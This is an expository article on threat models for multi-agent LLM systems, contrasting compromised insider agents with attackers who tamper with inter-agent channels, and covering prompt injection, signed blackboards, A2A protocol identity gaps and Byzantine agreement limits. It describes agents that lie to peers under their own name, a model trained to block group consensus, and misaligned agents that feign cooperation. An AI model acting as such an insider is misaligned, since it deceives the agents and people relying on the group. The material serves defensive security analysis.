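# Insiders and Channel Attackers: Threat Models for Multi-Agent LLM Systems

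## The two adversaries and the systems they attack

A large language model (LLM) produces text in response to text. An LLM agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop, keeps a record of what has happened so far and lets the model act through tools, such as by searching the web, editing a file or booking a room. A multi-agent LLM system has two or more of these agents working on one job. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of such systems, defines them as having at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another through messages, stored information, joint decisions or delegated actions. The participants may all run on the same model. A single agent that samples ten answers from its model and takes the most common one does not qualify.

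Agents can cooperate this way only if they act on one another's words, and two adversaries exploit that. A compromised participant, or insider, is a member of the system that pursues a hidden aim using only the access its membership gives it. A channel attacker is an outsider that can read, change, add or remove messages between members. Both can get the same false sentence to the same honest agent, but the attacks differ in whose name the sentence carries and who can notice the attack.

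### How agents talk to each other

In the simplest arrangement, agents message each other directly. Each agent has a list of agents it can receive from and a list it can send to, and together these lists define the system's topology. In a chain A → B → C, agent B receives only from A and sends only to C. In a complete topology, every agent can send to every other agent.

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature in which several copies of the company's coding agent work under a lead and communicate by direct message. Each teammate has a mailbox, a file on the user's machine, and any teammate can write to any other by name. Teammates also claim work from a shared task list. The software labels each incoming message as coming from another session and not from the human user, so one teammate cannot give consent on the user's behalf.

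In a group chat, all agents read and post to a single thread. Microsoft's *Group Chat*, a documentation page for the AutoGen framework, builds one in which a writer, an illustrator and an editor produce a children's story. A manager picks the next speaker, either in rotation or by asking a language model. The sample program ends the chat when a message with the source "Editor" contains the word "APPROVE". The decision to stop therefore depends on a name that the posting agent's own code fills in and that nothing in the sample checks, which is reasonable for a tutorial.

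A blackboard replaces the conversation with a shared store, where agents post entries and read those of others without having to address anyone. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), LLM systems typically implement the board as a shared dictionary, database or structured document; the guide's sample entry holds a value, an author and a timestamp. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, also removed the agents' private memories. In each round of their system, a control unit, itself a language model, reads the board and selects which agents act next. Each selected agent takes the whole board as its prompt and writes its output back. A falsified entry therefore enters the prompt of every agent that acts while it remains on the board.

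The blackboard architecture comes from Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system developed at Carnegie-Mellon University in the 1970s. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes a set of independent programs called knowledge sources. One proposed syllables, another built words from the syllables, and another tried to parse phrases. They did not call each other directly. Each wrote its hypotheses to a global database, the blackboard, and a change there triggered whichever programs had registered for that kind of change. Any knowledge source could add a hypothesis or modify an existing one. Later systems adopted the design, whose history Nii (1986) traces in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*. Hearsay-II's designers expected the knowledge sources to make mistakes, so every hypothesis carried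 a credibility rating and competed with rivals. They had no reason to expect a program built to post false hypotheses. Open write access was harmless when all the programs came from one laboratory, but it can be exploited when agents have different owners.

### What a threat model has to state

A threat model specifies who the adversary is, what it can do and know, and which property the defender wants to protect. Yang and colleagues require it to include the adversary's position, capabilities and persistence, along with the protected party and property. It should also list the adversary's knowledge separately, because that knowledge often determines whether an attack is realistic.

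An adversary's position is where it stands in relation to the system, and the survey distinguishes four such places. Two attackers at the same position can still differ in capability, such as whether they can alter messages, redirect them, edit the shared store or change who belongs to the group. A threat model therefore has to specify both position and capability. For example, an attacker on the network who can only listen calls for different defences from one who can rewrite messages.

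In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) ask separately whether an attacker who controls some of the agents reporting to a manager knows the honest agents' answers, the rule the manager uses to combine the answers, and the model the manager runs on. They concede that seeing the honest answers may require a compromised channel, and treat that case as an upper bound on the threat. An insider that reads every agent's replies to the manager may therefore be both an insider and an eavesdropper, and a study that grants this access without comment has merged the two adversaries.

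Persistence covers how long the adversary keeps its access and how long its effects last after that access ends. An attacker who changes one message in one round may lose access by the next, while a false entry in a permanent store continues to affect the system.

The protected property is the easiest part of a threat model to leave vague. A group of agents may need to agree, be right, keep a secret or finish its task, and an attack can break one of these properties while leaving another intact. For example, four agents that unanimously settle on a wrong answer have still reached consensus. Message integrity is narrower still. It guarantees only that a message arrives as its named sender wrote it, so an insider can lie without violating it.

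### The insider and the channel attacker, defined

*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines the insider as an agent with the same kind of inputs and outputs as the honest agents but the opposite aim. The system runs in rounds. In round *t*, agent *i* sees a local context consisting of the task, its own system prompt (the standing instructions its operator gave it) and the earlier messages and decisions of its neighbours, the agents whose output is visible to it. It then produces a pair (*m*, *y*), where *m* is a message to the neighbours and *y* is the decision it currently declares. The honest agents try to maximise a utility *U* between 0 and 1, which measures how well the group's outcome serves its goal, and the insider chooses its pairs to lower *U*. The insider cannot alter the other agents directly, so it can only persuade them, using misleading arguments, selective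 agreement and deliberate ambiguity.

*Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, specifies what the insider cannot do. The insider cannot modify honest agents' prompts, memories or outputs, and it observes the whole group only if every agent can see every other. The earlier model allows several coordinating insiders, while the later one has a single insider.

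Ju and colleagues give their insider fairly generous knowledge. It knows the number of agents, the topology and the protocol, as every member does, and it has transcripts of past runs. It also knows the honest agents' system prompts, though some tests relax this assumption. It never sees the models' weights or internal states. In a real deployment, an insider on one company's team would probably know the other agents' system prompts, but a stranger's agent on an open network probably would not.

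*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the reference point for the channel attacker. Its attacker intercepts and changes the messages sent to one victim. It controls no agent and cannot tamper with messages between other agents, databases or tools. It knows the group's task, but not the topology or the models. The intended setting is a decentralised system whose agents run on different servers and communicate over a network open to eavesdropping. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that such tampering can succeed because communication between agents typically lacks cryptographic authentication, and agents often rely on conversational context and role descriptions to establish who is speaking.

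That is a deliberately weak channel attacker. One who reaches the storage behind a blackboard can do more, because every agent reads from it.

Suppose agent *j* sends message *m* to agent *i*. If *j* is an insider, *m* may be false, but *i* receives exactly what *j* sent. If a channel attacker sits between them, *i* receives a different message *m′* and still attributes it to *j*. Integrity holds with the insider and fails with the channel attacker, even if *i* receives the same words in both cases.

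| | Compromised participant | Channel attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Can read | Its own instructions, and the messages and entries its role lets it see | Whatever crosses the links or boards it holds; for He and colleagues, only messages bound for one victim |
| Can write | Messages and entries under its own name | Extra messages or entries, if it can insert as well as intercept |
| Can alter | Its own contributions; those of others only if its role permits editing | Other agents' messages in transit, or entries they have already posted |
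| Can delete | Only what its role may remove, though it can always stay silent | Messages it withholds, or entries it removes from a board it can edit |
| Can forge | Content: a false claim under its true name | Authorship: words under the name of someone who did not write them |
| Reach | Its neighbours directly, everyone else through them | Every agent that reads from the link or board it holds |
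| Knows | The configuration and past transcripts; for Ju and colleagues, also the honest agents' prompts | The task and the traffic it intercepts; for He and colleagues, not the topology or the models |
| Cannot do | Change another agent's prompt, memory or output | Control any agent, or touch what never crosses its channel |

Real designs can blur the line between these two adversaries. One of Han and Zhang's agents is a "cleaner", which removes useless or redundant messages from the board. If the cleaner turned hostile, it could delete an honest agent's objection without exceeding its permissions. It would be an insider with one of the channel attacker's powers. The mailboxes in Anthropic's agent teams raise a related problem because they are ordinary files. The software validates each entry when it reads a mailbox and discards those in the wrong format, and in one operating mode a classifier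 also reviews messages before delivery. Neither step, as Anthropic describes it, proves who wrote an entry. A process that could write to those files would therefore be in a channel attacker's position, and that process might belong to a teammate. So a threat model for a particular system has to list the permissions that go with each role, because the label "insider" doesn't specify them.

The outside content author is neither an insider nor a channel attacker. This adversary has no access to the channel but writes material, such as a web page, that a participant may later read. The attack, called prompt injection, works if the participant's model reads the text as data but obeys it as an instruction. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) puts this adversary in the same threat model as one who compromises an agent to make another take an unauthorised action. The grouping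 suits that paper's defence, which blocks forbidden actions whatever led the agent to attempt them, but it is too coarse for working out where a false message came from. The author of a web page cannot see the agents' exchanges or change what B sends to C. But one successful injection can turn an honest reader into an insider, which then sends false messages under its own name.

### How a participant becomes an insider

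Experiments usually begin with the insider already in place. In a real system, the insider first has to get in, and how it gets in determines what is needed to remove it.

Wang and colleagues note that a system may include agents from untrusted third parties. They add that when different parties administer the agents, a malicious party controls all of its own agents, which can then collude. Replacing a bad agent with another from the same owner does not help, so the system has to exclude the owner.

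An attacker can also take over an honest owner's agent by exploiting a weakness in the machine or network it runs on, or by stealing the credentials that identify it to the group. The agent's model may still be sound even though the attacker writes its messages. New credentials and a clean machine should make the agent trustworthy again, but they don't undo the messages it has already posted.

A tampered model is harder to spot. Someone alters the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, before the operator installs it. Ju and colleagues showed that weights can encode a hostile aim when they made their insider for a consensus game. They trained a small language model on malicious instructions, then rewarded it for keeping the other agents from agreeing. Inspecting the system prompt would not fully explain such an agent's behavior, and every agent running on the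 same weights would share the fault.

An adversary can inject text without access to the agent's machine or its weights. *PropGuard* (2026) lists system prompts, memory entries and the outputs of external tools as places where an adversary can compromise an agent's local inputs. A poisoned search result may drop out of the agent's working text when the task ends, but the agent may retrieve a poisoned memory entry again in later tasks.

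Finally, an agent may do harm without any outside party, because training can leave a model with aims that diverge from the group's. Sun and colleagues cite research on "agentic misalignment" as a sign that agents that seem cooperative can do strategic harm while appearing to keep to their roles. Locking out intruders does not help in this case, and a fresh copy of the same model would have the same aims.

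### Four agents choose a meeting slot

*Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a testbed for attacks on agents that share blackboards, uses a larger version of the following task. Four agents, A to D, each keep one person's calendar and cannot see the other calendars. They must schedule a meeting for 10:00, 13:00 or 16:00. Each agent posts the times its person can make on a shared board, and the group picks the earliest time that suits all four people.

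| Agent | True availability | Board when D is an insider | Board when an outsider edits B's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 13, 16 | 10, 13, 16 | 10, 13, 16 |
| B | 10, 16 | 10, 16 | **16** |
| C | 10, 13, 16 | 10, 13, 16 | 10, 13, 16 |
| D | 10, 16 | **16** | 10, 16 |
| Result | 10:00 | 16:00 | 16:00 |

If all entries are honest, the meeting is set for 10:00. Suppose D has a hidden goal of moving it to 16:00. D posts that its person is free only then, and the group moves the meeting. A, B and C see a well-formed entry that D wrote and nobody altered, and nothing on the board contradicts it. The evidence that the entry is false is in the calendar of D's person, which the other three agents cannot open.

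Now suppose D is honest and an outsider with access to the board's storage wants the same result. The outsider changes B's entry from "10, 16" to "16". A, C and D see a well-formed entry under B's name, which looks no more suspicious to them than D's lie did. But if B reads the board again, it finds a statement it never made, so one honest agent has proof, at least for itself, that something is wrong.

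B may have trouble sharing that proof with the others. If it posts "I wrote 10 and 16", they cannot tell whether someone edited the board or B is an insider lying about what it wrote, unless there is a record the attacker could not reach. The outsider may also delete B's message before anyone reads it.

Small design changes affect which attacks are possible. An append-only board, where agents can add entries but not edit them, stops a hostile D from rewriting B's entry, but an outsider could still bypass the board's tools and edit the underlying file. If the agents used direct messages instead, D could tell A that only 16:00 works and tell C that only 13:00 does. A board prevents this if it shows every reader the same version. If C read a web page with a planted instruction to offer only 16:00 and obeyed it, the others would see a genuine entry by C, just as they would if C's owner had ordered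 the lie.

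## What cryptography guarantees against an attacker on the channel

In the meeting example, B knew that somebody had edited its entry but could not convince A, C and D. A digital signature on the entry would have let B prove it. Signatures and the tools that go with them are decades old, and they work against a much stronger attacker than the one He and colleagues describe, who can reach only one victim's messages. They protect message integrity, which an insider does not violate by lying.

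### The Dolev–Yao attacker

The standard model of an attacker on a network comes from Dolev and Yao's *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983). They asked whether two users can exchange a secret text while a "saboteur" controls the line between them. The saboteur can obtain every message, keep it from arriving and put another in its place. It is also a legitimate user with its own keys, and can start a conversation with anyone. It is limited only by the cryptography, since Dolev and Yao assume that nobody can decrypt a text without the right key or tamper with the public directory of keys. According to *The Dolev-Yao model*, a section of the textbook *The Modelling and Analysis of Security Protocols*, virtually all later work in the field has used this intruder, which can delete, replay, fake and redirect messages.

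Such an attacker can read a secret message without breaking any cipher, as one of the paper's examples shows. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a text with B's public key, but only B's private key decrypts it. User A encrypts a secret text *M* for B and sends it with A's name attached unencrypted. B confirms receipt by returning *M*, encrypted for the named sender. The saboteur, Z, intercepts A's message, replaces A's name with its own and sends it on to B. B then returns *M* encrypted for Z, and Z reads it.

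The fix is to put A's name inside the encrypted text, next to *M*, where Z cannot change it. Dolev and Yao prove this version secure, then show that adding a second layer of encryption around *M* makes the protocol insecure again. Z can intercept B's confirmation and enclose it in an opening message of its own. A, following the protocol, decrypts the contents and returns them encrypted for Z. After two such exchanges, Z has *M*. Informal arguments easily miss such attacks, so the paper offers a formal model and methods for checking protocols against it.

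The saboteur Z in a Dolev–Yao proof holds a user's keys, so the proof covers insiders, but only in that Z's membership does not help it learn what A and B tell each other. If A itself is hostile and sends B a false *M*, the protocol still delivers it intact and in secret.

### Which power each tool removes

A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key that the sender and receiver share. The receiver recomputes the tag and checks that the two match. An attacker without the key cannot produce the right tag for a message it has altered or invented. But the receiver could also have made the tag, so it doesn't prove to anyone else that the sender wrote the message. If four agents share one key, any of them could have written any message tagged with it.

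A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. B signs with a private key that only B holds, and anyone can check the signature with B's public key. A can therefore pass B's signed message to C without C having to trust A. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* names message injection and impersonation as attacks that multi-agent systems add. Both fail against receivers that check signatures, as long as the attacker doesn't have any member's private key.

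Language models complicate this a little. A signature is valid only for the exact text that was signed, so if B summarises A's signed message for C, A's signature does not cover the summary, and C has to trust B unless B attaches the original. Ordinary software also has to check the signature and show the model the verified name separately from the text. Otherwise a member could sign a message with its own key but begin the text with a line naming B as the sender, and the receiving model would have to work out who wrote it.

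A valid signature stays valid, so an attacker can record a signed message and deliver it again later. To prevent such replays, the sender includes a conversation identifier and a sequence number in the signed part of each message, and raises the number by one each time. The receiver rejects any message whose number it has already accepted in that conversation. If message 8 follows message 6, the receiver can also tell that message 7 is late or missing. A receiver that loses track of the sequence numbers when it restarts will accept old messages again.

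Encryption prevents an attacker from reading messages, but the attacker can still see who writes to whom, when, and roughly how much. Encryption also does not always prevent changes. With some ciphers, flipping one bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit after decryption, so an attacker who knows where the hour appears in a message can change it without decrypting the message. The current version of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, therefore combines encryption with authentication.

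Cryptography cannot stop an attacker on the channel from deleting or delaying messages. Sequence numbers reveal a missing message only when a later one arrives, so they cannot reveal that an attacker has blocked B's last message. The receiver can set a deadline and raise an alarm if nothing arrives by then, but agents may take seconds or hours over a task, so a deadline short enough to detect an attack will often trigger false alarms about slow agents. The better remedy is to add a second route that the attacker does not control.

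### A board whose readers can check it

Suppose the four agents use a blackboard without trusting its storage. Each agent generates a key pair when it joins and receives the list of names and public keys by a route the attacker cannot alter. None of the guarantees that follow hold if the attacker can put its own key next to B's name.

The agents first sign their entries. Each signature covers the author's name, the text, an identifier for the meeting and the author's sequence number.

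A hash chain then links the entries. A hash function *H* turns a text of any length into a short value, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same value. Entry *e*ₖ includes the hash of the previous entry, *h*ₖ₋₁ = *H*(*e*ₖ₋₁), and its author signs that hash along with the rest of the entry. Changing an early entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the value in the next entry. The hash of the newest entry, called the head, therefore identifies the whole history. Someone who controlled the storage could edit an entry and recompute every later hash if the entries were unsigned, but the signatures mean they would also need the private key of every later author. When two agents post at once, both build on the same predecessor, so one has to sign again.

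Finally, the board is append-only, and its software lets agents add entries only under their own names. These permissions restrict members but not an attacker who edits the underlying file. Signatures cannot prevent such an edit, but they let every reader detect it.

The agents post in the order A, B, C, D. Their calendars are the same as before, so honest entries lead to a meeting at 10:00. The table shows what the other agents notice as the signed part grows.

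| What happens | Text and name signed | Meeting and running number signed too | Hash chain added |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider changes B's "10, 16" to "16" | Noticed | Noticed | Noticed |
| An outsider swaps in a signed "16" that B posted for last week's meeting | Accepted; meeting moves to 16:00 | Noticed | Noticed |
| An outsider deletes B's entry | Looks like silence from B | Looks like silence from B | Noticed, because C's entry carries the missing hash |
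| B posts a correction as the fifth entry and an outsider deletes it | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted, unless a reader has kept the newer head |
| D posts "16" although its person is free at 10:00 | Accepted; meeting moves to 16:00 | Accepted; meeting moves to 16:00 | Accepted; meeting moves to 16:00 |

After the edit, A, C and D can each see that B's signature does not match the word on the board, so B no longer has to persuade anyone that the entry was altered. They still lack a valid entry from B. If the outsider damages every new one, the group knows it is under attack but may never agree on a time.

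The outsider cannot move this meeting by deleting B's original entry, since removing a constraint never rules out 10:00, but it can do harm by deleting a correction. Suppose B's 10:00 slot fills up and B posts a fifth entry, "16". If the outsider deletes that entry, the first four still form an unbroken chain, and the others meet at 10:00 without B's person. B will notice the deletion if it reads the board again, and it can send its signed correction to the others directly.

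D's lie passes every check because D really wrote it. How a group can agree despite lying members is a separate problem with its own theory.

### When the board's operator misbehaves

Whoever runs the board's server has more power than an outsider who breaks in once. Signatures prevent the operator from forging entries from B, but the operator can still reject or delay an entry, restore an earlier version of the board, or show different versions to different readers.

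After B's correction, the operator could show all five entries to B and C but only the first four to A and D. B and C would then expect to meet at 16:00, and A and D at 10:00, even though every signature is valid and both chains are intact. If A then posts "10:00 confirmed", its entry builds on D's entry and skips B's correction, so B and C would see a break in the chain if they read it. The operator therefore has to hide A's confirmation from B and C, and from then on must hide each pair's new entries from the other.

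The agents can catch this by comparing heads over a route the operator does not run, such as direct messages. Suppose A reports four entries and B reports five, and the first four match. Either a slow server or a dishonest one could cause this, and B can fix the gap by forwarding its signed correction to A. Once A's confirmation is posted, the two boards have different fifth entries, which delay cannot explain. If the operator has to sign every head it hands out, A and B then hold two conflicting signed heads for the same position and can prove the deception to anyone. A signed receipt for each posted entry gives its author similar evidence if the entry never appears.

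Such comparisons need an honest partner and a route between agents that bypasses the board. Without that route, the operator carries the comparisons too and can drop them. If A compares only with D, and D works with the operator, D will tell A that nothing is wrong.

### Compromised servers and stolen keys

Operators often call a system encrypted when they mean that the connections between its servers are encrypted. TLS protects a message only while it travels from one machine to the next. The receiving server decrypts the message and may store it unencrypted in a database, log or mailbox file. An attacker inside that server can read the message and, if it carries no signature, alter it without breaking TLS. Encrypted connections also don't protect a database that is itself exposed, as happened at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

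Disk encryption helps against someone who steals the disk, but does little against someone acting through the running server, which decrypts the data for its own use. The writer of each entry can instead encrypt it for its intended readers, so that the server stores only unreadable text. But a language model that coordinates a blackboard system may also need to read the entries. Han and Zhang's control unit, for example, reads the board to choose the next agent, so it needs a key, and its machine also holds the decrypted text. An agent that calls a model hosted by another company sends the decrypted text to that company too.

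A stolen key causes a different failure. A valid signature proves that somebody used B's private key, and readers infer that B did. An outsider with a copy of the key can therefore post entries that pass every check described so far, and the other agents will attribute them to B.

The group may still detect the theft. If B keeps working, two different entries may appear with the same sequence number, or B may find an entry it never wrote. The group can then revoke the key, so that members stop accepting it, but they also have to decide which of B's earlier entries to believe. The chain fixes the order of the entries, but somebody still has to work out when the theft happened. Keys that expire within hours limit the damage, as does hardware that signs without releasing the key. An intruder on B's machine could still ask that hardware for signatures, so a takeover of the machine is worse than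 the theft of a copied key, but only while the intruder stays.

### Outsiders and insiders in sensor networks

Security researchers distinguished outsiders from insiders long before LLMs. Karlof and Wagner (2003), in *Secure Routing in Wireless Sensor Networks*, analysed networks of small radio devices that pass measurements from neighbour to neighbour until they reach a base station. They define an outsider as an attacker with no special access to the network, and an insider as an authorised participant that "has gone bad". They also count an adversary who has stolen a device's keys, code and data as an insider, even if the adversary attacks from their own laptop. This classification helps defenders choose countermeasures, because the network's checks treat the thief and a compromised device alike.

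Karlof and Wagner found that encrypting and authenticating every radio link with one key shared by all devices stops most attacks by outsiders. An outsider then cannot join the network, invent devices or place itself on most routes. Two kinds of attack still work because they relay genuine packets, whose authentication codes remain valid, to devices that would not otherwise hear them. In a wormhole, the attacker carries packets over a private link to a distant part of the network, so that devices far apart take each other for neighbours. In a HELLO flood, the attacker rebroadcasts a greeting so powerfully that devices throughout the network believe the sender is close by.

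They judged the shared key completely ineffective against insiders. It also lets one captured device pose as any other, including devices that do not exist. They proposed giving each device its own key, shared with a trusted base station that helps neighbours verify each other and limits how many neighbours a device may have. A captured device can then act only under its own identity, but it can still drop the packets it should pass on. Sending copies over several routes with no device in common gets a message through unless the attacker holds a device on every route.

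An insider can also lie about itself. In one protocol that Karlof and Wagner examined, each device announces its cost of reaching the base station, and a hostile device can attract the surrounding traffic by announcing a cost of zero. Authentication would confirm which device made the announcement, but not whether the cost was true. Karlof and Wagner preferred protocols that route by geographical position, partly because neighbours can notice when a claimed link is longer than radio range. The meeting agents have no similar way to check D's calendar.

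The analysis is based on reasoning about protocol designs rather than measured attacks, and some of its constraints are dated. The devices had 4 kilobytes of memory and were too limited to use digital signatures at all. For an agent, a signature takes very little computation compared with a call to its model, so designers of agent systems have little excuse for using a single shared key. The conclusion about insiders still holds when agents use signatures. Against insiders, the most that Karlof and Wagner hoped for was graceful degradation, with performance falling roughly in proportion to the share of compromised devices. A group of agents that follows one persuasive liar does much worse than that.

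### Identity and signing in the Agent2Agent protocol

Agents from different companies need common rules for identifying each other. Google proposed such rules, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), in April 2025 (Kong, Lin et al., 2025, *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*). Version 1.0 was completed in about March 2026, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide on the website of the foundation that hosts the protocol. In A2A, one agent acts as a client and sends requests to another, the server. Each server publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, skills and address, and the credentials it expects.

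The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* relies mostly on ordinary web security. It uses MUST for requirements, SHOULD for requirements that allow exceptions, and MAY for options.

| Matter | Rule in version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Encrypted connections in production | MUST |
| Server authenticates every incoming request | MUST |
| Client checks the server's TLS certificate | SHOULD |
| Provider signs the Agent Card | MAY |
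| Client verifies a signature before trusting a card | SHOULD |
| Signature on an individual message | No field for one |

The third row matters more than its wording suggests, because a client that skips the certificate check may open a properly encrypted connection to an attacker posing as the server. The client then sends its credentials, often a token that works for whoever holds it. With that token, the channel attacker can pose as the client and appear to be a participant in the system.

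Ghumare explains that a signature protects an Agent Card's integrity, but the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. This fits the specification better than the description in the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*, which presents signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification". A card's signature may include a web address from which the client can fetch the public key. An impostor can therefore copy a trusted agent's card, change the server address, sign the result with its own key and supply the address of the matching public key, and the signature will verify. The signature assures the client of the provider's identity only if the client already knows which key belongs to the provider. The specification permits a store of trusted keys for this purpose but does not require one.

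Individual messages have no comparable protection once they leave the connection. A message in the specification has eight fields, including an identifier, the text and a role that marks the sender as client or server, but none holds a signature or a sequence number. This matters little on a single connection, where TLS exposes changes and replays, but it matters in a chain of agents. If agent A asks B and B asks C, C can authenticate B but cannot check what A said, and B can later deny what it said to anyone who was not on the connection. Two parties could agree to put signatures in the message's metadata field, which allows extensions, but an agent that does not know the extension would normally ignore them.

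Credentials can travel down the same chains. When an agent needs permission during a task, for example to access a calendar, it can pass the request back to its client, which may pass it further. The specification advises sending the credential straight to the agent that needs it, over a separate secure channel. Ghumare warns that if the parties instead send it along the chain, every agent on the way can read it. A compromised agent could then act with another agent's authority, unless the credential works only for the agent that asked for it.

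## What agreement theory guarantees against a lying participant

D can put a valid signature on a lie, even when it sends A and C conflicting direct messages. This is a Byzantine fault, in which a participant may behave in any way, including telling different peers different things. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Lamport later wrote that the paper's main purpose was to attach the name to a result they had already published, because problems told as stories attract more attention.

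In the story, a commanding general sends an order to several lieutenants, and some of them, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent. The meeting agents face this problem four times, once for each agent that sends out its availability.

### Three agents and one liar

Three agents cannot solve the agreement problem if one of them may lie and the messages are unsigned. Suppose A sends a time to B and C, who then tell each other what they received. B receives "10:00" from A, and C tells B that A said "16:00". If A is honest and C is lying, B has to use 10:00, because that is what A sent. But if A is the liar, it may have told B 10:00 and C 16:00, and C's report is true. B receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to use 10:00 in both. By the same reasoning, C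 has to use 16:00 when A is the liar, so the two honest agents end up with different times.

The result extends to larger groups. Let *n* be the number of agents and *f* the number of liars the group should withstand. If some method worked for *n* = 3*f*, three agents could use it by each simulating a third of the group. A single lying agent would control only *f* of the simulated agents, which the method can withstand, so the three real agents could reach agreement despite one liar, which is impossible. A group therefore needs *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. Lamport and colleagues show that this bound still holds when the agents need only approximate agreement, such as times within ten minutes of each other.

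With four agents and one liar among them, one round of relaying is enough for the honest agents to agree. A sends its entry to B, C and D. Each passes on what it received to the other two, then takes the majority of the three versions it holds. If A is honest and D lies, B has two true copies and one false one. If A is the liar and sends three different entries, B, C and D all end up with the same three versions and apply the same fallback.

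Sharing one entry this way takes nine messages. To withstand *f* liars, the agents need *f* + 1 rounds, and each added round multiplies the number of messages. With ten agents and three liars, the last round alone takes 3,024 messages for a single entry. Ordinary software can handle that, but a system that calls a language model for every relay would be very slow and expensive.

An honestly run blackboard makes the relaying unnecessary, because every reader sees the same entry. But readers can still interpret it differently. Lamport and colleagues point out that when several processors read the same wire, a faulty device can send a marginal signal that some read as 0 and others as 1. Natural language is often ambiguous in a similar way. If D posts "ten is possible, though four is when it really works", one model may record 10:00 and another 16:00.

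### Signatures and late messages

With signatures, three agents are enough. If A signs "10:00" for B and "16:00" for C, B and C can forward the signed entries to each other. Both then hold contradictory entries that only A could have signed, so they know that A lied and apply the same fallback. C also can't invent a claim about what A said. Lamport and colleagues prove that this method works against any number of liars, given enough rounds of forwarding.

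That result is about distributing one sender's value. Often each agent instead starts with its own value, and if all honest agents start with the same value, the group has to adopt it. The liars must then be a minority, *f* < *n*/2, according to *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (2017). Suppose A and B start with 10:00, C and D start with 16:00, and all four follow the protocol. A and B can't rule out that C and D are both liars, in which case the group has to adopt 10:00. C and D have the same reason to insist on 16:00, so the four can't agree.

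All of this assumes that an agent can tell when a message is missing, which requires a known maximum delay and clocks that stay roughly in step. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, studied partially synchronous networks, where a maximum delay exists but nobody knows it, or holds only after some unknown moment. This describes LLM agents better, because their reply times are hard to predict. Under partial synchrony, a group needs *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 even with signatures. Newer protocols stay within the same limits. For example, the one in *From Few to Many Faults* (2025) withstands fewer than *n*/2 liars when delays have a known maximum, but fewer than *n*/3 under partial synchrony.

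The minimum of 3*f* + 1 participants follows from how long an agent can wait. The *f* liars may never reply, so an agent has to act after hearing from *n* − *f* of the *n* participants. Any two sets of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* members. If *n* = 3*f*, the sets may share only *f* members, all of whom may be liars who signed one thing for one set and something else for the other. Adding one more agent guarantees that the sets share an honest member. With three agents, B could sign "10:00" for A and "16:00" for C while the messages between A and C are still on their way. A and C would discover the conflict when they compared signatures, but only after both had decided.

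### Counting a tampered channel as a faulty participant

These theorems count faulty participants, and an attacker on the channel seems to fit the same count. If B's messages arrive altered, the others can't tell whether B or the line is at fault, so the defender can treat B as the liar. Lamport and colleagues do this for unsigned messages, where a failed line between two processors is indistinguishable from the failure of one of them. Their method therefore withstands up to *f* failures, whether of processors or lines. Several failed lines at one processor count as a single failure.

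The arithmetic is right, but the guarantee may no longer cover the agent under attack. The four agents with unsigned direct messages and one round of relaying can withstand one fault. Suppose all four are honest, but an attacker rewrites everything B receives so that every entry reads "16", and B relays these entries in good faith. For each of one another's entries, A, C and D receive one false copy and two true ones, so they settle on 10:00 by majority, as the theorem guarantees. B settles on 16:00. The theorem still holds because B counts as faulty, and the guarantee covers only the other participants. Excluding a lying insider does the group no harm, but here the excluded agent is the victim, and its user misses the meeting.

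An attacker who can reach different agents' links needs to change only two messages. A's true entry is "10, 13, 16". The attacker changes it to "16" in A's message to B and in the copy that C relays to D. The table shows what each agent then holds about A, with the attacker's changes in bold.

| Agent | Directly from A | Relayed by B | Relayed by C | Relayed by D | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
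| B | **16** | | 10, 13, 16 | 10, 13, 16 | 10, 13, 16 |
| C | 10, 13, 16 | 16 | | 10, 13, 16 | 10, 13, 16 |
| D | 10, 13, 16 | 16 | **16** | | 16 |

D holds one false copy that the attacker wrote and another that B passed on in good faith, and together they outvote the true copy. D therefore expects to meet at 16:00 and the others at 10:00. No single faulty agent can account for this, because the attacker changed one message between A and B and another between C and D. The attacker has compromised no agent, but the defender still has to count two faults, and the group can withstand only one.

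In general, altering *f* + 1 links with no agent in common is enough to exceed the limit, and a group of 3*f* + 1 agents is always large enough to contain that many such links. Dwork and colleagues likewise reject counting every late message as a fault of its sender or receiver. If a protocol's deadline is too short, all the processors may soon count as faulty under that rule, and the theorem guarantees nothing about what faulty processors decide.

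*Iterative Approximate Consensus in the presence of Byzantine Link Failures* (2014) models faulty links directly, defining a link as faulty when the message received differs from the message sent. The faulty links may change from round to round, and a single adversary may control them all. Tseng (2016), in *Recent Results on Fault-Tolerant Consensus in Message-Passing Networks*, surveys such models. Several assume that every participant is honest, so the guarantee covers everyone, including B. The limit is also different. Agreement can survive *f* altered links if removing any 2*f* links leaves the network connected. Four fully connected agents meet that condition for one link but not for two, which fits the example.

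Tseng also describes a model that limits the number of faulty links at each agent instead of the total. The total number of faulty links that a group can tolerate then grows with the square of its size. This model fits an attacker who controls a few links at each agent, but not one who controls every link into B.

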